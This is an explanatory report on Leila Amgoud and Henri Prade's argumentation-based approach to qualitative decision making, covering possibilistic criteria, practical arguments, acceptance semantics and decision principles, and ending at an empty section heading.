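# Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade on using arguments to make and explain decisions

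## Why a ranking of options does not explain a choice

Argument-based decision making is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program chooses between options by building arguments for and against each one, discarding the arguments that do not hold up, and comparing the rest. Leila Amgoud and Henri Prade, computer scientists at IRIT, a research institute in Toulouse, developed a formal account of it between 2004 and 2009. Amgoud's background was in formal argumentation and Prade's was in possibility theory, which handles uncertainty without probabilities. *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009), the fullest statement of their account, describes how arguments help someone select an option and then explain or justify it.

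A method can be good at making decisions and still fail to explain them. Most formal methods rank options with a decision criterion, a formula that gives each option a value. In *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* (2006), Amgoud and Prade objected that such a formula combines the whole decision process in one expression, so an end user cannot understand why an option is good or why it is better than another. The objection applied partly to Prade's own earlier work, since the formulas come from possibility theory, which he and Didier Dubois had proposed as a basis for decision theory in 1995.

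### Two formulas and an umbrella

In textbook decision theory, a decision maker multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the largest sum. This requires numerical probabilities and utilities, which people seldom have. Someone may be sure that rain is more plausible than snow without knowing how much more. Possibility theory needs only ordered scales. Levels on such a scale can be compared, and the scale can be reversed, but adding or averaging levels makes no sense.

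In *Using Arguments for Making Decisions*, Amgoud and Prade (2004) start with a list of pieces of knowledge, each with a certainty level, and a list of goals, each with a priority. They use these lists to grade the plausibility and utility of every possible state of the world. A state that contradicts nothing on the knowledge list gets the top plausibility level. Any other state gets the reversed certainty level of the most certain piece of knowledge it contradicts, so the more certain that knowledge is, the less plausible the state. Likewise, a state that meets every goal gets the top utility level, and any other state gets the reversed priority of the most important goal it misses.

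Write $u(\omega)$ for the utility of a state $\omega$, $\pi_d(\omega)$ for its plausibility once the decision maker has taken option $d$, and $n$ for the operation that reverses the scale. The pessimistic criterion is

$$E_*(d) = \min_{\omega} \max\big(u(\omega),\, n(\pi_d(\omega))\big)$$

For each state, this criterion takes the higher of the state's utility and its implausibility. The lowest of these levels is the value of the option. A terrible but far-fetched state has little effect on that value, because its implausibility is high. A state that is both bad and plausible makes the value low, however good the other outcomes are. The older maximin rule rates an option by its worst possible outcome, while this criterion is milder because it uses the worst outcome that is reasonably plausible.

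The optimistic criterion swaps the two operations and drops the reversal:

$$E^*(d) = \max_{\omega} \min\big(u(\omega),\, \pi_d(\omega)\big)$$

Here a single state that is both plausible and good is enough to give the option a high value.

The 2004 paper applies the formulas to an example from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. The sky is cloudy, and someone must decide whether to take an umbrella. An umbrella would keep them dry but is a load to carry, and without one they will get wet if it rains. Amgoud and Prade leave the levels as letters. This report instead uses a scale from 0 to 4, where the digits are only names for ranks and $n$ turns 4 into 0, 3 into 1, and so on. Staying dry has priority 4, walking unburdened has priority 1, and the rule that clouds bring rain has certainty 3.

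| Option and state | Utility | Plausibility | Higher of utility and reversed plausibility | Lower of utility and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Umbrella, no rain | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No umbrella, rain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No umbrella, no rain | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The pessimistic value of an option is the lowest entry in its rows of the fourth column, which is 3 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it. The optimistic value is the highest entry in its rows of the last column, which is 3 for taking the umbrella and 1 for leaving it. Taking the umbrella therefore ranks higher on both criteria.

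The user receives "3 against 0". Those figures contain nothing about rain or carrying things, and a choice between two restaurants could produce the same pair. Going without an umbrella also has an advantage, since it certainly leaves the walker unburdened, but this does not affect that option's value of 0.

"Impossible to understand" is still too strong for a case this small, since anyone who has the table can point to its third row and say that the trouble is rain. But the table needs a row for every state, and twenty yes-or-no facts make more than a million states. A row is also a poor reason, because it specifies every fact in the state, relevant or not. Amgoud and Prade wanted to keep the formulas' axiomatic justifications, so they looked for arguments that would yield the same ranking. They proved that such arguments exist for consistent knowledge and goals.

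Both formulas compare a utility with a plausibility. These grade different things, so the comparison is meaningful only if certainty and priority share a common scale. The 2004 paper assumes that they do. Aligning the two differently can change the recommendation. If we swap the two middle levels in the example, clouds bring rain with certainty 1 and walking unburdened has priority 3. The pessimistic values become 1 with the umbrella and 0 without, so the pessimist still takes it. The optimistic values become 1 with the umbrella and 3 without, so the optimist leaves it at home. In general, the optimist takes the umbrella when the certainty of rain is higher than the priority of walking unburdened. Few people have compared the certainty of rain with the importance of free hands, and it is not obvious that the two can be compared. A user who disputes the recommendation may be disputing how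 someone aligned the two scales, and no argument about rain or loads will reveal that.

### When an argument survives attack

The formulas also require consistent knowledge, but real knowledge is often inconsistent, as when the forecast was for sun and the sky is black. To handle such conflicts, Amgoud and Prade turned to formal argumentation, and above all to Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignored what arguments are made of and considered only which arguments attack which others. An attack is a conflict between two arguments, such as when the conclusion of one contradicts a premise of the other.

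Suppose argument *a* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *c*. Argument *c* might be "the sky is grey, so it will rain", *b* "the sky only looks grey, because this window has tinted glass", and *a* "the glass in this window is clear". Nothing attacks *a*, so it is accepted, and *b* is rejected because *a* attacks it. Since *b* is the only attacker of *c*, *a* defends *c*, which is accepted too. With more arguments, the procedure still starts by accepting those that have no attackers. It then adds any argument whose every attacker is attacked by an accepted argument, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to add.

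If two arguments attack each other and no third argument resolves the conflict, this procedure accepts neither. Less cautious rules in the same theory allow a reasoner to accept either one, but not both, so whether an argument is accepted depends on the rule being used.

Acceptance determines which arguments are fit to use, but not which option to choose. "The umbrella will keep you dry" and "the umbrella is a load to carry" are both true and do not conflict, so both are accepted. Somebody still has to weigh them against each other, and there was older work on weighing arguments to draw on.

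### Franklin, Fox and Parsons, Bonet and Geffner

Amgoud and Prade trace the idea of deciding by pros and cons to Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important personal matter. Franklin felt too ill-informed to advise him on what to decide, so he offered to explain how. He wrote that hard cases are difficult mainly because we never have all the reasons for and against in mind at once, so our inclination shifts as different reasons occur to us. His remedy was to list the reasons in two columns on a sheet of paper. The list helps a person remember the reasons, but a program can't use this method without a definition of what counts as a reason, a source of reasons, and a way to handle reasons that rest on a mistake. In 2004 Amgoud and Prade could name only two recent attempts to formalize the idea, and neither satisfied them.

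In 1997 Fox and Parsons, in *On using arguments for reasoning about actions and values*, tried to take a logic of argument that John Fox's group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London had used for beliefs and extend it to actions. Each argument has a sign. A single plus marks a reason in favour, a double plus marks something definite, and single and double minuses mark the equivalents against. Combining an argument that an action will bring about some condition with an argument that the condition is good or bad gives an argument about the action's expected value.

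Amgoud and Prade's main example is a patient with colonic polyps. The polyps may turn into cancer, cancer may kill, and loss of life is intolerable. Surgery removes the threat, which is an argument for it, but it also has side effects, which are an argument against it. Both arguments are rated a single plus. The argument for surgery starts from something intolerable but depends on two uncertain steps, while the argument against is certain but concerns a lesser harm. A separate argument, that side effects are preferable to loss of life, breaks the tie. The system then checks that no argument rules out surgery before committing to it.

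Amgoud and Prade called this calculus empirical, and the tie shows what they meant. The combined sign is a double plus only if both ingredients are, and a single plus otherwise. Fox and Parsons offer that rule because it seems right, without deriving it from any theory of uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the system cannot resolve a clash between an argument that makes an action absolutely required and another that makes it intolerable. A second objection in the 2004 paper, that Fox and Parsons make no explicit distinction between knowledge and goals, is less fair. They have no separate list of prioritised goals, but they keep arguments about beliefs apart from arguments about values, with different rules for each, and spend much of their paper explaining why.

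The other attempt was closer to what Amgoud and Prade wanted. In *Arguing for Decisions*, Bonet and Geffner (1996) wanted to model simple everyday choices with a procedure that was easy to justify and explain. Goals are positive (to achieve) or negative (to avoid), and each has a priority. Circumstances are likely, plausible or unlikely. A goal provides a strong, weak or empty reason for or against an action, depending on how likely the action is to bring the goal about. The procedure compares actions on the most important goal first and uses less important goals only to break ties.

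Bonet and Geffner also give an example in which someone is thinking of going out for the newspaper. Getting the paper matters most, then not getting wet, then not having to carry an umbrella. Staying at home drops out first because it brings no newspaper. Going without an umbrella drops out next because rain is plausible, so the walker takes the umbrella without having to consider the nuisance of carrying it. They define the goal that justifies a preference as the one on which the preferred option does better after tying on every more important goal. This gives the explanation "because otherwise you might get wet", which is a much better answer than "3 against 0".

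However, the procedure treats unlikely events as though they could not happen. Bonet and Geffner give the example of a patient who will die without treatment, but whose only treatment has unpleasant side effects and will probably fail. Since success is unlikely, their model counts death as the outcome either way, so it decides on the basis of side effects and recommends doing nothing. They concede that this is unreasonable. The possibilistic formulas give a better result. On the five-level scale, let the belief that the treatment will fail have certainty 3, survival priority 4 and avoiding side effects priority 1. Both options get a pessimistic value of 0, because death is fully plausible in both. The optimistic values are 1 for treatment and 0 for doing nothing. Amgoud and Prade allow the optimistic criterion to break pessimistic ties, which here favours treatment.

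Amgoud and Prade had different objections. In Bonet and Geffner's model, a reason concerns a single goal and draws only on facts, and the model does not separate pessimistic from optimistic attitudes. It also has no theory of inference by argument, so nothing in it corresponds to attack and defence. These are real limits, but the older model requires less of its user in one respect. Bonet and Geffner had criticised other qualitative theories for needing plausibility and priority on one scale, and they deliberately avoided this. They need only the order of the goals and a rough sorting of circumstances into three classes. Amgoud and Prade also later made one of the older model's distinctions themselves. In 2004 they had listed things to avoid among the goals, as negated goals, but their 2009 article keeps goals apart from rejections, the things a decision maker wants to avoid.

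The account took shape over five years. The 2004 paper built arguments in possibilistic logic, which is ordinary logic with a certainty level attached to each formula. *An argumentation-based approach to multiple criteria decision* (2005), which Amgoud and Prade wrote with the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, moved from uncertainty to choices that involve several criteria. It included an experiment on whether the proposed ways of comparing options are psychologically valid. The same year Amgoud, working alone, argued in *A unified setting for inference and decision* that inference is part of deciding. On this view, one first works out which statements have proper support, then sorts the options in the light of them. The 2006 paper returned to the pessimistic and optimistic criteria to explain them. The 2009 article combined these ideas in a framework with two steps. The first builds arguments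 for beliefs and options and finds the accepted ones, and the second uses those to compare options two at a time. Amgoud and Prade present it as the first general and abstract framework of its kind. Amgoud had already described the 2005 framework as general enough for decisions under uncertainty, on several criteria and by rule, so the claim to be first probably depends on the word "abstract".

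## What counts as an argument for or against an option

In a 2009 book chapter, *Argumentation for Decision Making*, Amgoud returned to Fox and Parsons's example of a patient with colonic polyps and sorted its arguments into two kinds. An epistemic argument is a reason to believe something about the world and contains only beliefs. For example, the patient has polyps, and polyps may lead to cancer, so the patient may have cancer. A practical argument is a reason for or against an option and draws on goals as well as beliefs. In this case, the patient may have cancer, surgery avoids loss of life in patients with cancer, and the patient wants to live, so there is a reason to operate.

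The case contains four practical arguments:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | The patient may have cancer, and surgery would then avoid loss of life | Surgery has side effects |
| No surgery | Going without surgery avoids the side effects | Polyps may lead to cancer, and a patient who has cancer and no surgery will die |

Suppose a pathologist concludes that the polyps are harmless. This conclusion attacks a premise in both the argument for surgery and the argument against forgoing it. If nobody can rebut it, both arguments fail. Only the arguments about side effects remain, and they favour leaving the polyps alone. The recommendation then changes to no surgery, even though the patient wants to live as much as before.

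Amgoud ranks every epistemic argument above every practical one, so the pathologist's attack succeeds even if the sample was unreliable. The reason for surgery survives only if another epistemic argument defeats the pathologist's. The original evidence for cancer can do this if it is more certain. In 2004, Amgoud and Prade let a practical argument withstand an attack based on less certain beliefs. The later rule is simpler, but it works well only if someone has supplied an explicit argument for every premise worth defending, because otherwise a rumour can defeat a well-founded reason to operate.

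### The triple

Amgoud's chapter leaves the inside of an argument unspecified. The 2004 paper had given an exact definition, in which an argument in favour of an option is a triple $\langle S, C, d\rangle$. Here $d$ is the option, the support $S$ is a set of pieces of knowledge, and the consequences $C$ are a set of goals. With $K$ for everything on the knowledge list and $G$ for everything on the goal list, the conditions are

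$$S \subseteq K, \qquad C \subseteq G, \qquad S \cup \{d\} \text{ is consistent}, \qquad S \cup \{d\} \vdash C$$

and $S$ must be as small, and $C$ as large, as these conditions allow. For surgery, the support is that the patient has polyps, that polyps lead to cancer, and that a cancer patient who has surgery survives. The only consequence is survival.

The support may contain only knowledge, so a hope cannot be a premise. The support must also be consistent with the option, because a contradiction entails everything in classical logic, and an inconsistent support would "prove" that surgery achieves every goal on the list. The symbol $\vdash$ means that the goals follow by deduction from the support and the option together, so making a goal more likely is not enough. Keeping $S$ small excludes unneeded premises, such as the patient's eye colour, while a large $C$ ensures that the argument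 includes every goal its premises secure. Amgoud dropped the requirement on $C$ in *A unified setting for inference and decision*, where each argument of this sort concerns a single goal, although she and Prade had criticised Bonet and Geffner a year earlier for using single-goal arguments.

An argument against an option has the same form, except that $S \cup \{d\}$ must entail the negation of each goal in $C$, so the consequences are the goals that the option defeats. In the argument against surgery, the support is "surgery has side effects" and the defeated goal is "no side effects".

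Deduction fits awkwardly with the word "may" in "polyps may lead to cancer". In the 2004 logic, the natural way to express it is to give the rule "polyps lead to cancer" a low certainty level, but any level above zero commits the reasoner to finding cancer more plausible than its absence in a patient with polyps. Most polyps never turn into cancer, so a careful doctor would leave the rule out, and then nobody can build the argument that a patient without surgery will die. The danger of cancer, which is for most patients the whole reason to consider an operation, is then represented only faintly, as a lack of full certainty that an untreated patient will survive.

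### Four types of practical argument

The 2009 article, *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, distinguishes four types of practical argument, because it lists goals and rejections separately and an option can do well or badly on either list. A traveller considering the night train to a conference can illustrate all four. The traveller's goals are to arrive before the opening talk and to sleep well, and the rejections are getting airsick and spending more than 200 euros. The last column of the table adapts the triple's notation, with $g$ for a goal and $r$ for a rejection.

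| Type | Argument about the night train | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| For: goal certainly satisfied | It arrives at seven and the talk starts at nine | $S \cup \{d\} \vdash g$ |
| For: rejection certainly avoided | Nobody gets airsick on a train | $S \cup \{d\} \vdash \neg r$ |
| Against: goal certainly missed | This traveller never sleeps well on trains | $S \cup \{d\} \vdash \neg g$ |
| Against: rejection certainly incurred | The ticket costs 240 euros | $S \cup \{d\} \vdash r$ |

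Amgoud's 2005 paper also had separate lists of goals and rejections, but an argument for an option had to cite a goal the option satisfies, and an argument against it had to cite a rejection it incurs. A patient who lists death and side effects as things to avoid therefore has an argument against each option and none for either. Avoiding death becomes a reason for surgery only if someone also lists survival as a goal. The four types remove this dependence on wording, but they don't cover the "recommending arguments" that the 2005 paper allowed. In these, a rule prescribes an option without mentioning any goal, as when a hospital protocol requires surgery for large polyps.

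It is less clear that missing a goal differs from incurring a rejection. If we enter a rejection $r$ as the negated goal $\neg r$, as the 2004 paper did, then avoiding $r$ satisfies that goal and incurring $r$ misses it. The four types then reduce to two and the same premises prove the same conclusions, so we cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure by logic alone.

The difference between goals and rejections depends on where the decision maker puts the neutral point. In *Argumentation Theory and Decision Aiding*, Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias discuss a recruiter who regards a candidate's marks as insufficient below 12, good from 12 and very good from 14. If the goal is at least 14 and the rejection is anything below 12, a candidate with 13 misses the goal but avoids the rejection, while a candidate with 9 misses the goal and incurs the rejection. A single list could hold two goals, "at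 least 14" and "at least 12", but it would not show that missing the higher mark is a disappointment while missing the lower one is a defect. This matters if the method of comparison treats defects differently, for example by eliminating candidates who have them before considering anyone's merits. If it treats all failures alike, keeping a separate list of rejections doesn't affect the comparison.

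Ouerdane and colleagues also object that the 2005 version for several criteria builds the grading of goals into the knowledge base, so nobody can dispute it during the process. The same objection could also be made to the two lists in the 2009 article. The traveller can argue about whether the train will be late, but there is no type of argument about whether spending 240 euros belongs among the rejections.

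### Options with unknown effects

Suppose there is also an untested new drug for polyps. The patient cannot deduce whether it will save a life or whether it will have side effects, so none of the four types of argument applies. In the 2004 paper, the pessimistic version considers only arguments for an option, so the drug gets the lowest possible value, while the optimistic version considers only arguments against, so the drug rates as highly as a treatment that meets every goal. Neither version allows the ignorance itself as an argument, though a doctor would probably mention it first.

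Amgoud and Prade (2007), in *Practical reasoning as a generalized decision making problem*, left no such gap. They compared sets of plans and described arguments against a set as based on its bad consequences or its lack of good ones. Their formal definition covers only the lack of good ones. It says there is an argument against a set whenever the set contains no plan for some desire that the agent has good reason to pursue, even without proof that the desire will be frustrated. This is reasonable for an agent that knows which plan serves which desire, but in the drug example it would count a lack of evidence as an objection.

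### Why a wish cannot attack a belief

Epistemic arguments can attack practical ones, but Amgoud does not allow attacks in the other direction, because they would permit wishful thinking. Amgoud and Vesic (2010), in *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems*, describe wishful thinking as deciding by what is pleasant to imagine instead of by evidence. Without this restriction, "leaving the polyps alone would spare me the side effects" could attack "I may have cancer". If the attack succeeded, the patient would reject that belief and the reasons for surgery that depend on it.

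Amgoud and Vesic proved that under this ban, adding a practical argument, however strong, never changes the status of an argument for a belief. The ban still allows the stakes of a decision to legitimately influence inquiry. For example, "A mistake could kill me, so I want a second biopsy" is a practical argument for a further option, getting the biopsy, and doesn't attack any belief.

### When arguments for rival options attack each other

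Amgoud's work gives two answers to whether practical arguments may attack one another. In the 2009 chapter they may not, because each one identifies an advantage or weakness of an option, and Amgoud wanted the decision maker to have all of them before weighing any. If the weaker ones were discarded early, a method that would have counted them could recommend the wrong option. The acceptance step therefore removes a practical argument only when the beliefs it rests on fail, and the options are compared afterwards. The 2009 article uses the same order, which has since become the usual one. Vesic and Yun (2025), in *Argumentation-based Applications for Decision-making*, describe the typical process as acquiring arguments, determining which are acceptable, and then comparing options by the arguments that support them.

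Amgoud, Yannis Dimopoulos and Pavlos Moraitis took the opposite approach in a 2008 model, which Amgoud and Vesic restate. Since the decision maker can choose only one option, arguments for different options attack each other. An attack fails if its target is at least as strong as the attacker. The model uses only arguments in favour, because its purpose is to reproduce the pessimistic criterion. Vesic's 2008 master's thesis, *An abstract argumentation framework for decision making*, which Amgoud supervised, likewise derived a status for each option and a ranking of the options from arguments and the defeats among them.

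The result depends on the rule for accepting arguments. Grounded semantics is the technical name for Dung's cautious step-by-step procedure. Preferred semantics looks for the largest sets of arguments that are free of internal attacks and defend all their members, and there may be several such sets. Each option then has one of four statuses, listed here from best to worst:

- **Acceptable:** at least one argument for the option belongs to every set.
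- **Negotiable:** no argument for it belongs to every set, but at least one belongs to some.
- **Non-supported:** there are no arguments for it.
- **Rejected:** there are arguments for it, but none belongs to any set.

Grounded semantics produces a single set, so under it no option is ever negotiable.

Amgoud and Vesic use an abstract example to show the effect of new information. It fits a tenant choosing between a flat on the hill and a flat by the river. The hill flat has a balcony and a low rent. The river flat has a tram stop outside, which the tenant values more than the balcony but less than the low rent. The tenant then learns that the tram line has closed, and this belief defeats the argument from the tram stop. Nothing defeats the argument from low rent. Only the stronger argument from the tram stop counts against the argument from the balcony, so the closure defends the balcony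 argument. The hill flat is therefore acceptable, and the river flat is rejected.

Then the tenant learns that the river flat is on the same street as their sister's house, and cannot say whether this matters more or less than a balcony or a low rent. The new argument and each of the two arguments for the hill flat now defeat each other. Under grounded semantics, only the argument about the tram line survives. All the practical arguments are rejected, so both flats are rejected and tie.

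One argument for the losing option has cancelled the recommendation without refuting anything, since the rent is as low as before. According to Amgoud and Vesic, a new argument makes an acceptable option lose that status when it supports a different option, no accepted belief defeats it, and it defeats every argument for the acceptable option that accepted beliefs defend or that was previously unattacked. It doesn't have to be stronger than those arguments, since being incomparable with them is enough. In the model, equal importance has nearly the opposite effect from incomparability. If the tenant had judged the sister exactly as important as the low rent, neither argument would have defeated the other and both flats would have been acceptable.

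Suppose there is a third flat, about which the tenant knows nothing. In the model, this flat is non-supported because there are no arguments for it, and non-supported options rank above rejected ones. The third flat came behind the hill flat before the news about the sister, but now it comes first. If an agent then offered a reason in its favour that turned out to be false, the third flat would become rejected and lose its lead. An option can therefore rank lower with a bad argument in its favour than with no argument at all.

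Part of the problem is that grounded semantics gives the same label to the argument about the tram stop, which evidence has refuted, and the argument about the low rent, which is only deadlocked. Preferred semantics separates them. It produces one set with both arguments for the hill flat and another with the argument about the sister, so both flats are negotiable and rank above the unknown one. Amgoud and Vesic consider preferred semantics more suitable for their model, but the reasons they give are that preferred sets always exist and that more options come out acceptable.

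Prakken observes in *Combining epistemic and practical reasoning* that such work has essentially applied the same attitude, either cautious or bold, to both kinds of reasoning. Caution makes sense for beliefs, because a tenant who has heard conflicting reports about the tram can suspend judgement. It makes less sense for choosing a flat, since the tenant has to live somewhere. The two-step design of the 2009 article rules out this deadlock. Because the line is closed, the tram stop no longer counts as an argument, but the balcony, the low rent and the sister all remain accepted arguments that the tenant still has to weigh.

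## How accepted arguments decide between options

To weigh the accepted arguments, the tenant needs a measure of each one's strength and a decision principle, which is a rule for comparing two options by their accepted arguments. Amgoud and Prade worked out such a measure in 2004, starting with the simple case in which the knowledge and goals are consistent and no argument attacks another.

### Strength in the umbrella example

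Amgoud and Prade give each argument for an option two grades, a certainty level and a weight. An argument's certainty level is that of the least certain piece of knowledge in its support. To find its weight, they take the most important goal that the argument does not secure and reverse that goal's priority, so missing a more important goal gives a lower weight. An argument that secures every goal has the top weight. To compare arguments, they use the lower of the two grades as each argument's strength.

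Amgoud and Prade rate an argument against an option by its weakness rather than its strength. They take the certainty of the argument's premises and the priority of the most important goal that the option defeats, reverse both so that high values become low, and use the higher result. An objection is therefore weak if its premises are doubtful or if the option defeats only minor goals.

To apply these grades to the umbrella example, take a scale from 0 to 1 with $n(x) = 1 - x$. Let staying dry have priority 1, walking unburdened priority 0.5, and the rule that clouds bring rain certainty $\lambda$. The pessimistic formula gives 0.5 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, and the optimistic formula gives 0.5 and $1 - \lambda$. The four arguments give the same values:

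| Argument | Certainty | Goal that sets the weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| For taking it: it keeps the walker dry | 1 | Walking unburdened (missed) | $\min(1, 0.5) = 0.5$ |
| For leaving it: the walker is unburdened | 1 | Staying dry (missed) | $\min(1, 0) = 0$ |
| Against taking it: it is a load | 1 | Walking unburdened (defeated) | $\max(0, 0.5) = 0.5$ |
| Against leaving it: clouds bring rain, and rain soaks a walker without one | $\lambda$ | Staying dry (defeated) | $\max(1-\lambda, 0) = 1-\lambda$ |

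The optimist therefore takes the umbrella if $\lambda$ is 0.75 and leaves it if $\lambda$ is 0.25. As the second row shows, free hands make no difference to the pessimist because the weight of that argument depends entirely on the goal it fails to secure.

Theorem 1 in the 2004 paper extends the match in the first two rows to every option. Together with its corollary, it amounts to

$$E_*(d) = \max_{A \text{ for } d} \min\big(\text{Level}(A), \text{Weight}(A)\big)$$

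so the pessimistic value of an option is the strength of the strongest argument for it, and a ranking by arguments keeps the formula's axiomatic backing. Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2016), in *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, report a view of Parsons and Fox that explains why such a result matters. On that view, numerical methods may owe their dominance to their solid theoretical basis, so people who build argument-based models need to relate them formally to classical decision theory. The theorem does not show that anyone should be a pessimist, or should prefer this formula to expected utility.

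### An extra objection that improves an option

Theorem 2 was meant to do the same for the optimistic criterion. In the paper's wording, the optimistic value of an option is at least $\alpha$ exactly when some argument against it has weakness $\alpha$, and the corollary picks the argument with the greatest weakness. This works in the umbrella example, where each option has only one argument against it, but fails when an option has two.

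Suppose someone is considering walking home and has two goals of priority 1, getting home before dark and staying dry. The walk will certainly end after dark, and there is evidence of certainty 0.1 that the walker will get soaked. The objection about darkness has weakness 0 and the one about rain 0.9. The optimistic formula gives the walk a value of 0, because every state that is at all plausible misses a top-priority goal. The corollary gives 0.9, but would give 0 without the objection about rain. Adding a reason not to walk therefore raises the option's value from the minimum to near the maximum.

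Amgoud and Prade's informal account supports the formula. They write that an option is better when there is no strong argument against it, and that they are interested in the "least weak" arguments against it, which are the strongest ones. That calls for the lowest weakness value:

$$E^*(d) = \min_{A \text{ against } d} \max\big(n(\text{certainty of } A),\, n(\text{priority of } A)\big)$$

where an option with no arguments against it gets 1. This version gives the walk 0, as it should. The slip is more than a misprint in the theorem, since the paper's definition of when one option is preferred to another also picks out the weakest objection to each.

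Even the corrected equation can fail, because an argument against an option has to show that the option will miss each individual goal the argument cites. Suppose a day trip leaves time for a museum or a beach but not both, and both goals have priority 1. The trip misses one of them in every possible state, so the formula gives 0. But neither goal is certain to be missed, so there is no argument against the trip and the equation gives 1. The strongest objection always sets an upper limit on the optimistic value, but the value can be below that limit when goals compete in this way.

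A year later, Amgoud's *A unified setting for inference and decision* got the direction right. Its optimistic comparison starts with the strongest argument against each option and prefers the option whose strongest objection is weaker. If these are equally strong, it compares the next strongest, and if one option runs out of objections first, that option wins. The rule therefore also decides between some options that the formula ranks equally.

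The same paper made the weight of an argument in favour depend on the importance of the goal it secures, so the argument from free hands rises from 0 to 0.5. Strength is still the lower of the grades for certainty and importance. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 therefore beats one with certainty 1 and importance 5. Amgoud conceded that this rule was open to discussion, because it treats certainty and importance as equally significant. For example, a patient may well care more about a slim chance of survival than about a likely small comfort.

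### Five principles and two jobs

*Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* sorts decision principles into three classes. A unipolar principle uses only the arguments for each option or only the arguments against it. A bipolar principle uses both kinds but keeps them separate. A non-polar principle merges all of an option's arguments into a single "meta-argument" and then compares the options' meta-arguments.

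Suppose someone has two job offers and ranks arguments from 1 to 3, with 3 the strongest. Job A pays very well, a pro of rank 3, but has a long commute, a con of rank 2. Job B has no cons and two pros of rank 2, flexible hours and good colleagues.

| Principle | Class | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest pro | Unipolar | 3 | 2 | A |
| Weakest con | Unipolar | 2 | None | B |
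| Strongest pro and strongest con, each compared separately | Bipolar | Pro 3, con 2 | Pro 2, no con | No verdict |
| Number of pros minus number of cons | Non-polar | 0 | 2 | B |
| The same net count, rank by rank from the top | Non-polar | 1 at rank 3 | 0 at rank 3 | A |

The arguments about both jobs are accepted and no facts are in dispute, so the recommendation depends entirely on the principle used to compare them. Each principle also implies a view of trade-offs that the job-seeker may not share. The plain net count treats the high salary as worth no more than flexible hours. The rank-by-rank count makes the salary worth more than any number of rank 2 advantages. Comparing pros and cons separately avoids both assumptions, but it gives no answer when one option has the better advantage and the other has the lesser drawback, as in many hard choices.

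### Putting pros and cons on one scale

Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2008) examined rules of this kind in detail in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*. They left out attack and acceptance and started from finished lists of pros and cons, in which each item has a level of importance. They assumed that the levels are far enough apart that a group of arguments is as important as its most important member.

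They found two faults in the bipolar principle from the table, each shown by an example. In the first, Lucy can stay at home or visit a magnificent estate on the Riviera where her sister-in-law will be mildly annoying. The estate is a strong pro and the sister-in-law a weak con, while staying at home has neither. Most people would expect her to go, but the principle cannot compare the two options. In the second, Luka is choosing between two equally expensive gyms. One has a squash court, which is a minor advantage, but its location is inconvenient, which is a more serious drawback. The price is the strongest con for both gyms, so the location is never considered and the principle favors the gym with the squash court.

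Both faults arise because the principle never compares a pro with a con. Dubois and colleagues therefore considered a rule that counts an argument against one option as an argument for the other and favors the side with the most important argument. Under this rule, Lucy goes to the Riviera. The gyms now tie because their price is the most important argument on both sides, and the rule ignores all less important arguments. They call this the drowning effect.

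They proved that this is the only complete rule that satisfies their axioms for reasoning with large steps between levels. But under this rule, an expedition to a remote forest with one supremely important attraction and one equally important danger ties with every other option. It ties with both a free coffee and no coffee, although the free coffee is better than none. As Ferretti and colleagues explain, classical decision theory counts preferences as rational only if they compare every pair of options and are transitive, so two options that tie with a third should also tie with each other. Separate comparison leaves some pairs uncompared, and this rule's ties are not transitive.

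Some of the trouble comes from a conflict between the axioms. Suppose two options share a pro of rank 2 and one of them has a second pro of rank 2. The options tie if a group of arguments is only as important as its most important member, but if shared arguments should make no difference, only the second pro counts and the option that has it should win. No rule can satisfy both demands. Dubois and colleagues kept every strict preference of the simple rule and looked for principled ways to break its ties. One refinement deletes the arguments the options share. In the gym example, this removes the price, and the gym with the better location wins.

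Their most refined rule also cancels pros against cons of the same rank and counts what is left, starting with the highest rank. In one example, Luc is choosing between two holiday destinations. The first has gorgeous scenery but is very expensive, and the local airline has a terrible reputation. The second is in an undemocratic region but has three minor attractions: a tennis court, a pool and a disco. All the other arguments are equally strong. Comparing pros and cons separately favours the first destination, because only it has a strong pro. The simple rule gives a tie. Under the counting rule, the scenery cancels one of the first destination's two strong cons, so each destination has one strong con left. The three minor attractions then decide in favour of the second.

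Dubois and colleagues showed that the counting rule is a special case of cumulative prospect theory, a numerical model from Tversky and Kahneman that subtracts the importance of the cons from the importance of the pros. For example, if rank 3 is worth 100 points and rank 2 is worth 10, Job A scores 90 and Job B scores 20, the same order as the rank-by-rank count. A user who rejects those point values as too extreme also has reason to reject the rule, even though it doesn't use points.

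### How people weigh lists of arguments

To test whether people actually compare options in any of these ways, Bonnefon and the computer scientist Hélène Fargier checked the predictions of seven rules against the choices that 62 people made in 33 situations (*Comparing sets of positive and negative arguments*, 2006). Rules that count arguments did better than the others, especially one that lets pros and cons cancel within an option.

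This is evidence against describing people as pure pessimists or optimists who look at one decisive argument. It is weaker evidence about everyday decisions, because it covers how people compare sets of arguments but not how they find arguments or reject bad ones.

It also does not show that counting is a good way to choose. The count depends on where one argument ends and the next begins. Suppose two restaurants each have one pro of the same rank, and the first restaurant's pro is "the food is good". If someone splits it into "the starters are good" and "the main courses are good", and gives both parts the original rank, the first restaurant now has more pros, although its food has not changed. Rules that look only at the strongest argument avoid this problem, but those are the rules that suffer from drowning.

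Amgoud and Prade's definitions differ on how to separate arguments. Two goals secured by one premise make one argument in 2004 but two in Amgoud's 2005 paper, so a rule that counts arguments could recommend different options on the same facts and goals. Anyone who wants to justify counting must first defend a way of separating arguments, and the experiment cannot supply one. Ouerdane and colleagues similarly complain that several argument-based models combine arguments only by number or strength, although decision analysts have a much wider range of procedures, and that it is unclear what justifies using one procedure over another.

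### What the multiple-criteria version takes for granted

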